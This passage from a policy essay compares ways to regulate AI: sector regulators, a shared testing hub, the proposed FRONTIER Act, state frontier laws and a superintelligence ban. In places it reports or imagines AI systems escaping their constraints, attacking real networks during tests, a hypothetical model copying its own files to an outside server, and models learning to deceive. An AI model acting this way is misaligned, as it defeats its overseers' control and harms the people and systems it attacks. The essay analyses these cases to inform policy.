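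Superhuman AI would weaken this argument less than the others, because discrimination and injury would be the same wrongs however capable the machine that caused them. But an agency learns of a harm only after some people have suffered it, and its experience is of little use with a harm it has never seen. An agency that has spent decades on unsafe factory floors knows a great deal about injuries but may know nothing about a system that hides its own mistakes.

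### Laws that already apply

A related argument is that AI has always been regulated. Obernolte told the same audience that theft is illegal whether or not the thief uses AI, so lawmakers do not need to make it illegal again. Officials of the other party have taken the same view. *A Digital Regulator Must Be Empowered to Address AI Issues* (MacCarthy, 2023) quotes Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission: "There is no AI exception to the laws on the books." Laws on unfair trade practices, on discrimination in credit, housing and employment, and on injuries from defective products all apply to AI.

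MacCarthy also shows how a rule for companies that use AI can affect the companies that make it. New York City forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias. The city has no general power over software companies, but a company that wants to sell hiring tools to employers there needs a product that passes the audit.

A regulator has also applied existing law to the developer of a general-purpose model. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority barred ChatGPT from the country and listed conditions for its return, and OpenAI brought it back in late April after addressing them. This supports the argument that existing law can govern new AI, but not the argument for sector regulation, because data protection law applies in every field.

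The argument from existing law is weaker if lawmakers also narrow that law. The White House asked that states be barred from penalising developers when a third party uses their models unlawfully. Under that rule, if a gang abroad used an American model to defraud pensioners, the law against fraud would still apply to the gang, but American prosecutors might never catch it, and the state could not penalise the developer. The White House also wanted Congress to strengthen law enforcement against such scams, but that would help only where the police can reach the criminals.

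Crimes such as fraud and theft also require a person with a guilty intention, and a case in July 2026 had no obvious one. An OpenAI system escaped its constraints and did what the Los Angeles Times wrote could count as "a string of white-collar felonies if it were human". A court might still hold a company liable for carelessness in such a case, but it would have to decide what care the company owed without a statute written for the purpose.

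### Electricity, nuclear power and the case against one agency

Opponents of a single AI regulator often compare AI to electricity. The Spectator Australia's *How should AI be regulated?* (2025) asks readers to imagine that a government had set up a Department of Electricity in 1900, with one code for everything that had a battery, a motor or a wire. Its officials would have had to write rules for houses, telephones, aircraft and toasters, and they would have failed. Governments instead put wiring rules into building codes and toaster tests into product safety law. People still die in electrical fires, but the essay argues that this arrangement has worked better than one electrical code, or no rules, would have.

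As a contrast, the essay cites the Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress created in 1946 to supervise all military and civilian uses of nuclear energy. The commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the safety work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. According to the essay, many energy analysts blame the two agencies and the litigious culture that grew up around them for the slow licensing of American reactors.

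The nuclear example shows that a central agency can be slow, but not how much of the delay the agency caused. The author also mentions the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima and a general turn in public opinion against nuclear power, any of which could have slowed construction. An agency that only regulated the industry might also have done better than one that had to promote it too.

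The other common fear about a new agency is that the industry would capture it. An AI regulator would oversee a handful of rich companies that hold most of the expertise, and McCarty's model of a complex industry predicts that such a regulator's policies would end up close to what the companies want. The agency could be both too slow and too friendly to industry if large companies welcome slow licensing as a barrier to new rivals. Sector bodies have the same weakness, since each depends on one industry for much of its information. Having many of them helps mainly because a company would have to capture each one separately.

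The comparison with electricity breaks down in several places:

- **The danger of electricity is the same everywhere.** Current can shock people or start fires, and inspectors of houses and toasters alike know what to look for. A general-purpose model can give bad medical advice in one product and help with a cyberattack in another.
- **Current has no faults of its own design.** The electricity from one power station is much like that from another, so inspectors can concentrate on the appliance. A flaw in an AI model reaches every product that a company builds on it, and the makers of those products may have no way to find it.
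- **Electricity replaced muscle.** *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that when machines took over physical work, people moved to mental work. If machines take over mental work too, including the work of inspectors, earlier technologies give little guidance about what comes next.

Governments also regulate electricity more than the comparison suggests. In the United States, state commissions oversee the utilities that sell power to homes, and a federal commission oversees its transmission between states. These bodies deal mostly with prices and reliability and don't regulate appliances such as toasters, but they do regulate the companies that make and deliver the current. A similar arrangement for AI would combine sector rules for products with a separate body for model developers.

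The Spectator essay does not always favour light regulation. It criticises the American tax exemptions for internet commerce that began in 1998, and it argues against giving AI companies special exemptions from the rules of the industries they enter. It ends by conceding, half-jokingly, that it would be proved wrong if machines did combine against humanity. If they cannot, sector rules like those for trucks and toasters might well be enough, but the comparison with trucks and toasters cannot establish that superhuman AI is incapable of this.

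### Whether to wait for evidence

At Chapel Hill, Huang advised governments to "regulate practical and actual harm, and not regulate theoretical and hypothetical harm", Business Standard reported. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group, makes a more careful case in its comments to regulators. It argues that a rule should correct a demonstrated market failure, suit the kind of failure, and bring benefits greater than its costs. It adds that when officials are uncertain, waiting has value because they will know more later.

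An invented example shows when waiting is the better choice. Suppose a rule costs $10 billion no matter when a government adopts it, and prevents all harm from then on. There is a one in four chance that the danger is real, and a year's experience will show whether it is. A government that waits adopts the rule only if the danger is real. The table compares each choice with never having a rule.

| Total harm if the danger is real | Part of the harm that falls in the first year | Expected gain from acting now | Expected gain from waiting a year |
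|---|---|---|---|
| $30 billion | $4 billion | −$2.5 billion | $4 billion |
| $200 billion | $4 billion | $40 billion | $46.5 billion |
| $200 billion | $200 billion | $40 billion | $0 |

Waiting is the better choice in the second case, even though the harm is very large, because the government can still prevent most of it once the evidence arrives, but not in the third, where the evidence comes too late to prevent any of it. The value of waiting therefore depends more on how quickly the harm comes than on how large it is. Harm from biased lending or poor medical advice would probably build up over months or years. A system that attacked computer networks or helped someone release a pathogen could do most of its damage before any law passed.

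The example also assumes that a government can act within a year of learning the truth. Obernolte and a Democratic colleague, Lori Trahan, published a 269-page draft law on AI in June 2026. They split it into eleven bills, and none had reached the floor of the House by mid-September. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute in November, writes that any bill could also be vetoed by a president who favours light regulation. Londono sees that as an opening for a modest law, but it is also a reason to doubt that Congress could respond quickly to a sudden harm.

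Huang's test also gives governments more reason to act than it did a few years ago. Henna Virkkunen, a senior European commissioner who was at the same G20 meeting, said the recent attacks by rogue AI models would require governments to coordinate closely. Those attacks were actual harms, so a government that followed Huang's advice could still regulate to prevent more of them. His advice would rule out laws against harms that no one has yet seen, including the worst ones people expect from superhuman AI.

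### AI as a normal technology

The case for sector regulators has a theory behind it as well as policy arguments. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes AI as the same general kind of technology as electricity or the internet. It calls those normal too, so the word does not mean minor. Narayanan and Kapoor intend the phrase as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. They argue against viewing AI as a separate species that might become superintelligent and act on its own.

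Their prediction rests on how long new technologies take to spread. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the three stages with a legal example. Training a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is innovation, and persuading law firms to use the tool widely is diffusion. Most of the recent progress in AI has been in invention. Narayanan's slides on the essay add that tests of a model do not show whether products built on it are useful.

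If AI is a normal technology, it will reach hospitals and banks one product at a time, and their regulators will have time to learn. According to a course page from Aalborg University, Denmark could mostly adapt its existing rules in that case, but might need entirely new institutions otherwise.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that superhuman ability would bring superhuman power. dkalish reproduces their diagram of the disagreement in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*. People who fear superintelligence assume that a more capable system is a more powerful one, so they concentrate on controlling it. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can prevent capability from becoming power. A program might be able to run an electricity grid better than any engineer, but it has no power over the grid until the operator connects it. They also point out that modern people have much the same brains as their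 distant ancestors but can change the planet's climate because of their tools and accumulated knowledge. AI may add to what people can do in the same way. Safety then depends largely on institutions and incentives, including the rules that decide when an operator may connect such a program.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a response on the forum LessWrong, accepts many of Narayanan and Kapoor's points about slow adoption but argues that they understate how far AI could change human life. It also criticizes the essay's treatment of extreme cases, noting that they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and say that their account of how people and AI will share work does not apply to it. The essay gives reasons to doubt that superhuman AI will arrive in the usual sense, but its account leaves out superintelligence, so it offers much less on how sector regulators would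 cope if it did.

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published a companion guide to *AI as Normal Technology* that replied to misunderstandings. They wrote that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable. They also argued that AI's benefits and harms come when people deploy it, not when developers build it, so institutions have many chances to step in. The incidents of 2026 count against this second claim, because AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems while developers and a government institute were still testing them. Hacking also turns capability into power more directly than any other ability, since a system that can break into a computer can take access that nobody granted. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that tighter containment would have prevented the incidents. That is probably true, but the developers and testers failed to contain the agents, and no sector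 regulator oversees how they run tests.

### A shared hub for the sector regulators

The hub-and-spoke model is the most defensible form of the position, because it does not require each agency to master AI alone. In Obernolte's account, which he has developed over several speeches, it works as follows:

1. A central body builds tests, evaluation methods and standards for AI models. Obernolte wants this hub to be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards institute.
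2. CAISI hands the sector regulators this "regulatory toolbox". They also get sandboxes for testing potentially malicious AI and a shared pool of technical staff.
3. Each sector regulator, or spoke, applies the tools in its own field and decides under its own law what result is good enough.
4. Congress says which matters belong to the federal government, and states remain free to legislate on the rest.

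Suppose CAISI built a test for how often a model invents facts, and one model did so in 1% of its answers. The FDA might refuse that model for a device that calculates drug doses. A banking supervisor might let a bank use it to draft letters that staff check before sending, and nobody would need to rule on its use in a game. The agencies would share the cost of the test and still reach different decisions, which fits the argument about pacemakers and games.

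The best argument for a central AI agency also supports the hub-and-spoke model. MacCarthy reported in 2023 that supporters of such an agency saw it as a reservoir of technical knowledge for the specialised regulators. Under this model, the regulators get that knowledge and keep their powers. If the hub is well equipped, the model also addresses the complaint, which TechRepublic repeats, that existing agencies are ill-equipped for autonomous systems.

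That is not yet certain. The Biden administration founded CAISI in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, dropping "safety". According to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*, Obernolte called its evaluations of models "essential", while Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wanted it to focus on standards. The difference matters to sector regulators such as the FDA, which could learn from a standard how to run a test but would need an evaluation to learn how a particular model performed.

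The June draft law would make CAISI permanent and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, as MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reported. CAISI's guidelines would be voluntary. The Cato Institute supports building up CAISI on roughly those terms, as a centre for voluntary cooperation and a source of expertise for regulators.

The main weakness of the sector-by-sector approach is that testing is voluntary, but sector regulators could partly make up for this. The FDA can refuse to authorise a device until its maker supplies the results of a CAISI test, so a developer that wants to sell to hospitals has a strong reason to cooperate. The same pressure would work in banking and aviation. It would not work on a developer that sells mainly to the public, or on one that has trained a dangerous model but not yet sold it. Some harms might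 also fall outside every sector.

Agencies that all relied on one shared test would also lose some of the resilience that comes from having many regulators. They could limit the loss by running their own trials as well, but that would use up some of the savings from sharing. The hub would help with superhuman AI only if its pooled testers could still evaluate the system.

Obernolte himself seems to think that giving sector regulators a toolbox is not enough for the most capable systems. In July 2026 he introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would base developers' obligations on what their systems can do, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

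## The case for rules on the most capable systems and their makers

An AI developer can create a danger before any hospital or bank has bought its model. For this reason, some people want rules on developers, and most of them want those rules in addition to sector regulation. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an early case for such rules in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper with 24 authors from universities, research institutes and AI companies. They worried about general-purpose models that could have abilities that threaten public safety, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon or evading human control. They did not think any model in use in 2023 had such abilities, but they wanted precautions in place before one did.

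One problem they described is that dangerous abilities can appear without warning. A general-purpose model picks up skills that nobody trained it for, and testers may not think to look for some of them. The FDA knew what to test in IDx-DR because the program performed only one task. Another problem is misuse, since the developer of a widely available model has to block every harmful request to stop a determined user who needs only one to get through. Models can also spread fast. A trained model is a file of numbers, so anyone who steals it or downloads a public copy can run it without the developer's safeguards. Once the file is on thousands of computers, nobody can recall it the way a manufacturer recalls a faulty batch of pacemakers.

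The evidence in the white paper was mostly suggestive. In one experiment it cites, researchers had a drug-discovery program look for the most poisonous molecules it could, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. But that program had a narrow purpose, and Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted rules would suit such programs better. The incidents of 2026, in which general-purpose systems attacked real computers during tests, are better evidence for their argument about unexpected behaviour.

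They wanted governments to set safety standards for frontier developers, require them to register and disclose what they are building, and enforce the standards. For enforcement, they considered an authority that could punish violations and a licence that developers would need before releasing, or perhaps before training, a frontier model.

### Why the company and not the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) accept that frontier AI may need special rules but think the law should apply to the company that makes it. Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale, and Ball joined the White House's science office after writing the paper.

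Some doubt that a law can pick out dangerous models reliably. Training compute, the usual measure, is becoming a worse guide to ability. A law could instead cover any model found to have a dangerous ability, but that would give developers a reason not to look for one. The public gets most of its knowledge of these risks from developers, so it would learn much less if they stopped looking.

Some dangers don't come from any single model. A company might guard a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also own two models that are fairly safe separately but dangerous together, such as one that is good at carrying out long tasks by itself but lacks knowledge of dangerous biology, and another that has the knowledge but can do little with it. Both models could comply with a rule that applied to each one separately.

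Use-based rules come too late for some of these harms. If a model learns during training to deceive people, a business that buys it can't see or fix the problem, and may itself be deceived. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think that use-based rules can be more burdensome than they look. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required companies other than small businesses to write a risk plan and an impact assessment for any AI that materially affected a person's access to jobs, banking and other services. An employer that advertised a job on social media might have needed both documents, because the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. A court could have rejected that reading as absurd, but employers would have had to rely on a court to do so.

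Ball and Ramakrishnan recommend an alternative modelled partly on bank supervision. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, so the FDA can concentrate on the drug. A bank can make a safe product risky overnight by managing itself badly, so supervisors watch the whole bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, because people find new ways to attack a model after its release and a flaw in one system can spread to others that the company builds with it.

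Their sample law covers any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing general-purpose AI. They count five to ten American firms at the frontier. Officials can establish what a firm spends more easily than what its model can do. Each company would report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found, so nobody would have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one.

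A company could try to escape such a law by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that the trick would be obvious with so few firms involved. They have more trouble with the objection that dangerous abilities may become cheap enough for small firms and individuals to have them too. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without other countries' help. They admit they have no very good answer, though they recommend heavy spending to protect infrastructure and think the leading companies would still need rules of their own.

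### Adding to the sector regulators

Anderljung and colleagues describe frontier rules as one part of a wider set of AI policies. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not want entity-based rules to be the only ones either, and they exclude narrow programs such as those that process insurance claims. This is because a sector regulator and a regulator of developers would look for different things. The FDA's trial established how accurately IDx-DR read retinas in ordinary clinics. An inspector at an AI company would not learn that, but could learn whether the company's model helps people break into networks and whether its files are safe from theft, which the FDA has no reason to check.

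Supporters also want to pool expertise because it is scarce. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect few officials to have the time and technical skill for frontier AI for the foreseeable future, and they want those officials to concentrate on the few companies that matter most. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reported that Britain, by contrast, had at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI and none dedicated to it.

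A hub that only advises the sector regulators would pool expertise too, but it would learn only what developers chose to show it about their models. Supporters of rules on developers therefore want the central body to have legal powers. Obernolte moved some way towards this view in 2026. His June draft would have had CAISI administer disclosure rules and audits for frontier developers, which LawAI, a legal research institute, calls a "quasi-regulatory role".

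### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and his Democratic colleague Lori Trahan turned that part of the draft into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, and introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July. Like the hybrid designs that Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss, it combines a compute threshold with tests of company size. It sorts developers into three tiers, each adding duties to those of the tiers below.

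| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model, report serious incidents, obey emergency orders |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, pass a yearly audit, register, report every three months on risks from internal use |
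| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over the past three years | Hire a licensed independent verifier |

A company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a higher tier. A company that raised $20 billion to build superhuman AI and sold nothing until it succeeded would stay in the lowest tier unless it belonged to a group with enough revenue. That tier requires no framework, audit or verifier, but the company would still have to report incidents, and the government could order it to stop.

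The bill targets "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given help that was not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder or theft, or evaded the control of its developer or user. A model that gave slightly worse medical advice to millions of people would fall outside the definition however many died, because there would be no single incident.

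Verifiers would have to judge whether, with the developer's precautions in place, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model has expected benefits of $50 billion and a one in 100 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $10 billion, so on the simplest reading the model passes. At a one in 15 chance, the expected loss is about $67 billion and the model fails. Nobody can estimate such chances that precisely, so much would depend on the verifier's judgement. Under this test, large benefits to a company and its customers can also justify a risk to everyone else.

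### One developer under the bill

Suppose the bill has been law for several years when an imaginary company, Norwood, trains its first frontier model. Norwood has spent $400 million and earned $20 million, so it is in the lowest tier. When it releases the model, it publishes a report on the model's intended uses, restrictions and any assessments of catastrophic risk.

Two years later, Norwood's spending over the past three years passes $1 billion, and it has $200 million in revenue. It now has 90 days to register with the Department of Commerce, arrange an audit and publish a framework. The framework must explain how Norwood decides which abilities would be dangerous, tests for them, protects its model files from theft, and chooses whether to release a model or use it internally. The auditor then checks whether Norwood follows its framework. A company that followed a weak framework could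 pass, although a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for frameworks.

When Norwood's revenue passes $5 billion and its spending passes $10 billion, it must hire a verifier to judge whether its framework and precautions are good enough. The verifier has access to Norwood's records, staff and systems, and it reports to Norwood and the government at the same time, at least every six months. In its first report, the verifier finds that Norwood does not monitor a model that writes the company's own code. Norwood has 14 days to describe what it will do about this, and the verifier then has seven days to give its opinion of that answer. By the thirtieth day, Norwood must send the government that opinion, along with its framework and a summary of the verifier's main findings.

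Then one of Norwood's models escapes its test environment and copies its own files to an outside server. The bill treats a loss of control or an unauthorised copy as a "critical safety incident" even if nobody is hurt, so Norwood has 72 hours to report it. If the incident threatened someone's life, Norwood would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. The verifier, which concludes that the model could soon attack hospital networks, must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

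The Secretary can then order Norwood to stop developing, selling or internally using the model. If there is no time for a warning, this provisional order takes effect at once and lasts up to 45 days. Norwood asks for a hearing on day 10, and the Secretary must decide by day 40. That leaves five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expires. The final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with new findings. Breaking an order costs up to $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

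The order binds Norwood and anyone who knowingly works with it, but it does nothing about the copy on the outside server if a stranger controls that server. The bill therefore deals better with unexpected abilities than with the spread of models. Its incident reporting rule is also weak, because the maximum fine for not reporting is $1 million a day. If Norwood hid the escape for a month to protect a product launch worth $500 million, it would risk a fine of about $30 million, which would not deter it even if it were certain to be caught. A court order or the loss of customers might deter it more.

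The bill would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The FDA could still refuse a medical device for being inaccurate.

### The state laws it would displace

Three states already have laws on frontier developers. Dunne (2026), writing for the Regulatory Studies Center at George Washington University, says the laws look intentionally coordinated, with shared definitions and core duties that each state has added to.

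| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Became law | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 | Not passed |
| Developers publish a safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the upper two tiers |
| Developers report safety incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, within 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yes | Yes, in the upper two tiers |
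| Distinctive feature | First frontier AI law in the country | A state oversight office | First audit requirement in the country | Licensed verifiers and emergency orders |

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. The clause appears to cover existing laws too, since Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of its targets. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect children, and apply laws that do not single out AI developers. Their attorneys general could also sue under the federal law.

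Sponsors of the bill defend this clause as a way to avoid a patchwork of 50 state laws. A patchwork is more plausible for AI law in general than for frontier safety law. According to IAPP's *The new frontier*, New York and California began with different definitions, duties and penalties, but New York amended its law to match California's within months. Carnegie Endowment (2026) also found that the New York law avoided adding to a patchwork. A federal law would still provide powers that no state has, such as ordering a developer to stop nationwide. But it might also prevent states from introducing the next useful rule, since the idea of compulsory audits entered American law through Illinois.

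### Broader proposals in Britain and America

In Britain, the main call for new AI rules in 2026 had more to do with human rights than with catastrophe. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, asked the government for a general AI bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The committee had heard evidence about sexualised deepfakes of women, prisoner profiling that affects ethnic minorities most, and software that flags workers for discipline without good cause. It found that many bodies regulate some part of AI but none coordinates them.

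The Joint Committee on Human Rights' main complaint was that British law usually applies when someone uses an AI system, so the duty falls on the user, who often has less money and knowledge than the developer. Large developers can also pass liability on to their customers. Regulators have no power to test a system before release or to block it. The committee wanted everyone in the supply chain, from designer to user, to have a duty to check for human rights risks, with heavier duties for riskier systems. Some uses would need prior approval and others would be illegal, and a single independent regulator would issue codes of practice and punish violations. According to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, the committee's recommendations on prohibitions also covered developing very powerful systems such as superintelligence.

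The data protection regulator had told the committee that it did not think the problems AI poses for privacy were "insurmountable under the current legislation". It may be right about privacy, where one law already covers every sector. But existing bodies lack the legal power to act before a system's release, and better coordination would not give them that power. The government had two months to respond to the committee's 20 recommendations (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*).

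Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic representative from Washington state, has proposed the most demanding rules for companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her National AI Charter Act, which she released as a framework on 1 October and had not yet introduced as a bill. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority. Charters would last ten years. Company boards would include a safety specialist, a union representative and a public interest advocate, and executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. High-risk systems would have to pass tests in government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order a shutdown.

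Jayapal would also forbid a company to own both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, and bar chartered companies from search, social media, banking and pharmaceuticals. Officials could check these limits fairly easily, as with the structural rules that reformers proposed for banks. Some of the other conditions are only loosely related to safety. A duty to bargain with unions, for example, may be good policy, but it would not reveal a dangerous model. Having Congress approve each large company would also invite lobbying over every charter. The framework does not yet define "AI company", so nobody can say how many businesses it would cover.

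### Capture and overreach

Critics can point out that the AI industry has helped make the case for regulating it. Several people who wrote the 2023 white paper worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. On 2 June 2026 OpenAI published a plan for Congress to turn the state laws into federal law and then bar the states from making their own. The FRONTIER Act, introduced seven weeks later, is very similar. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines OpenAI's plan.

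A company may welcome regulation because it keeps out smaller rivals, or because the rules are weak. The first explanation does not fit the FRONTIER Act well, since most start-ups that have spent less than $1 billion on AI have no duties under it, and the rest have few. There is more evidence that the rules are weak. The developer chooses its own verifier, and the Under Secretary can raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, even if dangerous models become cheaper to train. The Under Secretary would also have a large job and little money. The bill creates the post in a single definition, does not mention CAISI, and provides no funds apart from registration fees, whereas the June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI.

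Another problem is that the bill gives its powers to the Department of Commerce, which exists largely to promote American business. The old Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without a Senate vote. In November 2026 House Democrats began investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of the current Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had influenced his decisions, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The inquiry followed criticism that the department had been slow to act against a suspected chip smuggler, though the department says it handled the case properly. Whatever the inquiry finds, a regulator with those ties would have trouble convincing the public that it was independent.

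The bill has some defences against capture. The verifier reports directly to the government rather than through the developer, state attorneys general can sue if federal officials do not, and Congress's audit office would report every year on whether the verifiers are independent of the industry. These provisions would make it harder for an official friendly to the industry to hide a problem, but they would not force that official to issue an emergency order.

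Other critics object that such laws reach too far. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* (2025), Thierer, of the R Street Institute, told a House subcommittee that Congress must stop the "Europeanization" of American technology policy. He wanted a national framework that would help America win what he called "the computational revolution". Supporters of the FRONTIER Act answer that it covers only a handful of companies. In Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the Republican co-sponsor Scott Franklin contrasts the act with "one-size-fits-all mandates" that would burden start-ups. That is a good answer on cost, because a company that has spent $1 billion on AI in three years can afford an annual audit.

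The concern about power remains, because a cabinet secretary could halt a company's research for up to 45 days, during which courts could review the order only on constitutional grounds. An administration might use that power against a company it disliked. The secretary would have to give reasons, bear the burden of proof at a hearing and notify Congress within three days, and could not repeat a provisional order on the same facts. Earlier court review would give companies more protection, but delay is harmful if the danger is real, and a judge would be no better placed than the secretary to assess the model.

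### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The law firm expects members of both parties to introduce bills on frontier AI safety, including one requiring developers to be able to shut down their systems. Some members want to ban superintelligence.

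The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors by mid-November, but it will lapse when the new Congress begins in January unless someone reintroduces it. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan has been rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, and would require disclosures and audits when a company uses AI to build better AI with little human involvement.

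Democrats also disagree about who in Congress should write the law, much as they do about regulators. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee on AI to bring the work together, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, then running to lead the Senate Democrats, supported the idea because AI touches "so many different areas". Ron Wyden, who is about to chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first. The Republican Ted Cruz said that taking AI away from his Commerce Committee and the others "makes no sense". In the House, some incoming committee chairs have lobbied against a select committee to protect their own jurisdictions. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely Speaker, declined in October to rule one out. On 1 December the Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Van Hollen, and Schumer has not taken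 a side.

Whichever committee writes a bill, President Trump could veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Even if every Democrat voted to override, supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Cruz has said he hopes the parties can agree on catastrophic risk, so a narrow bill on frontier developers probably has a better chance of winning those votes than a general AI law or a system of charters.

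## The case for banning systems no one can regulate

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wants Congress to ban AI that surpasses people. In Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), he argues that if the industry's leaders admit "they are losing control", it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced.

The general argument for a ban picks up where the argument from ignorance ended. If even pooled experts could not tell whether a superhuman system was safe, no regulator would have good grounds for approving one, so nobody should build one. But people often accept things they can't explain. Surgeons used general anaesthetics for more than a century while nobody knew how they worked. They could see whether a patient woke up, and a bad dose harmed only that patient. The argument for a ban therefore needs three more premises:

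1. The harm would be irreversible, so people could not learn from the first mistake.
2. Governments can enforce a ban.
3. Waiting costs less than going ahead.

Sanders's examples only partly support the claim of irreversible harm. He told reporters that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. Chernobyl and past pandemics were terrible, but societies recovered, and several countries kept building reactors after Chernobyl. The case for a permanent ban depends on something worse, such as people losing control of their future for good.

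The evidence for a ban is mostly expert opinion. In the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the computer scientist Stuart Russell compares the pursuit of superintelligence to Russian roulette, and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, puts the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. Nobody has measured these odds. Amodei's figure covers AI in general, not just superintelligence, and he didn't say how much of the harm would be permanent.

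### When waiting is worth it

A simple calculation shows how the premises depend on each other. Suppose superhuman AI would bring the same benefit every year. Let *p* be the chance of disaster if a company builds it now, *q* the chance if everyone first waits for better safety research, and *N* the cost of the disaster, counted in years of lost benefits. Waiting *T* years is worthwhile if

*T* < (*p* − *q*) × *N*

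| How far waiting lowers the chance of disaster | Longest worthwhile wait if the disaster costs 5 years of benefits | Longest worthwhile wait if it costs 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| From 25% to 5% | 1 year | 200 years |
| From 2% to 1% | 18 days | 10 years |
| From 0.2% to 0.1% | 2 days | 1 year |

A small risk of disaster would justify a long delay if people could not recover from it, but even a large risk would justify only a short delay if they could. In either case, the delay is justified only if it makes the system safer. If research during the ban did not reduce the risk, the ban would only postpone the danger and the benefits.

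Enforcement matters for the same reason. Suppose one country bans a system with a 25% risk of disaster, but there is a 90% chance that another country builds it anyway with the same risk. If only the first such system matters, the ban lowers the overall risk from 25% to 22.5%. That would still justify a wait of 20 years if a disaster meant 1,000 years of lost benefits. But if the other country were more careless and its system had a 30% risk, the ban would raise the overall risk to 27%. Supporters of a ban in one country therefore need to believe either that other countries will join or that those countries' systems would be no more dangerous than the one banned.

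### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would work as follows:

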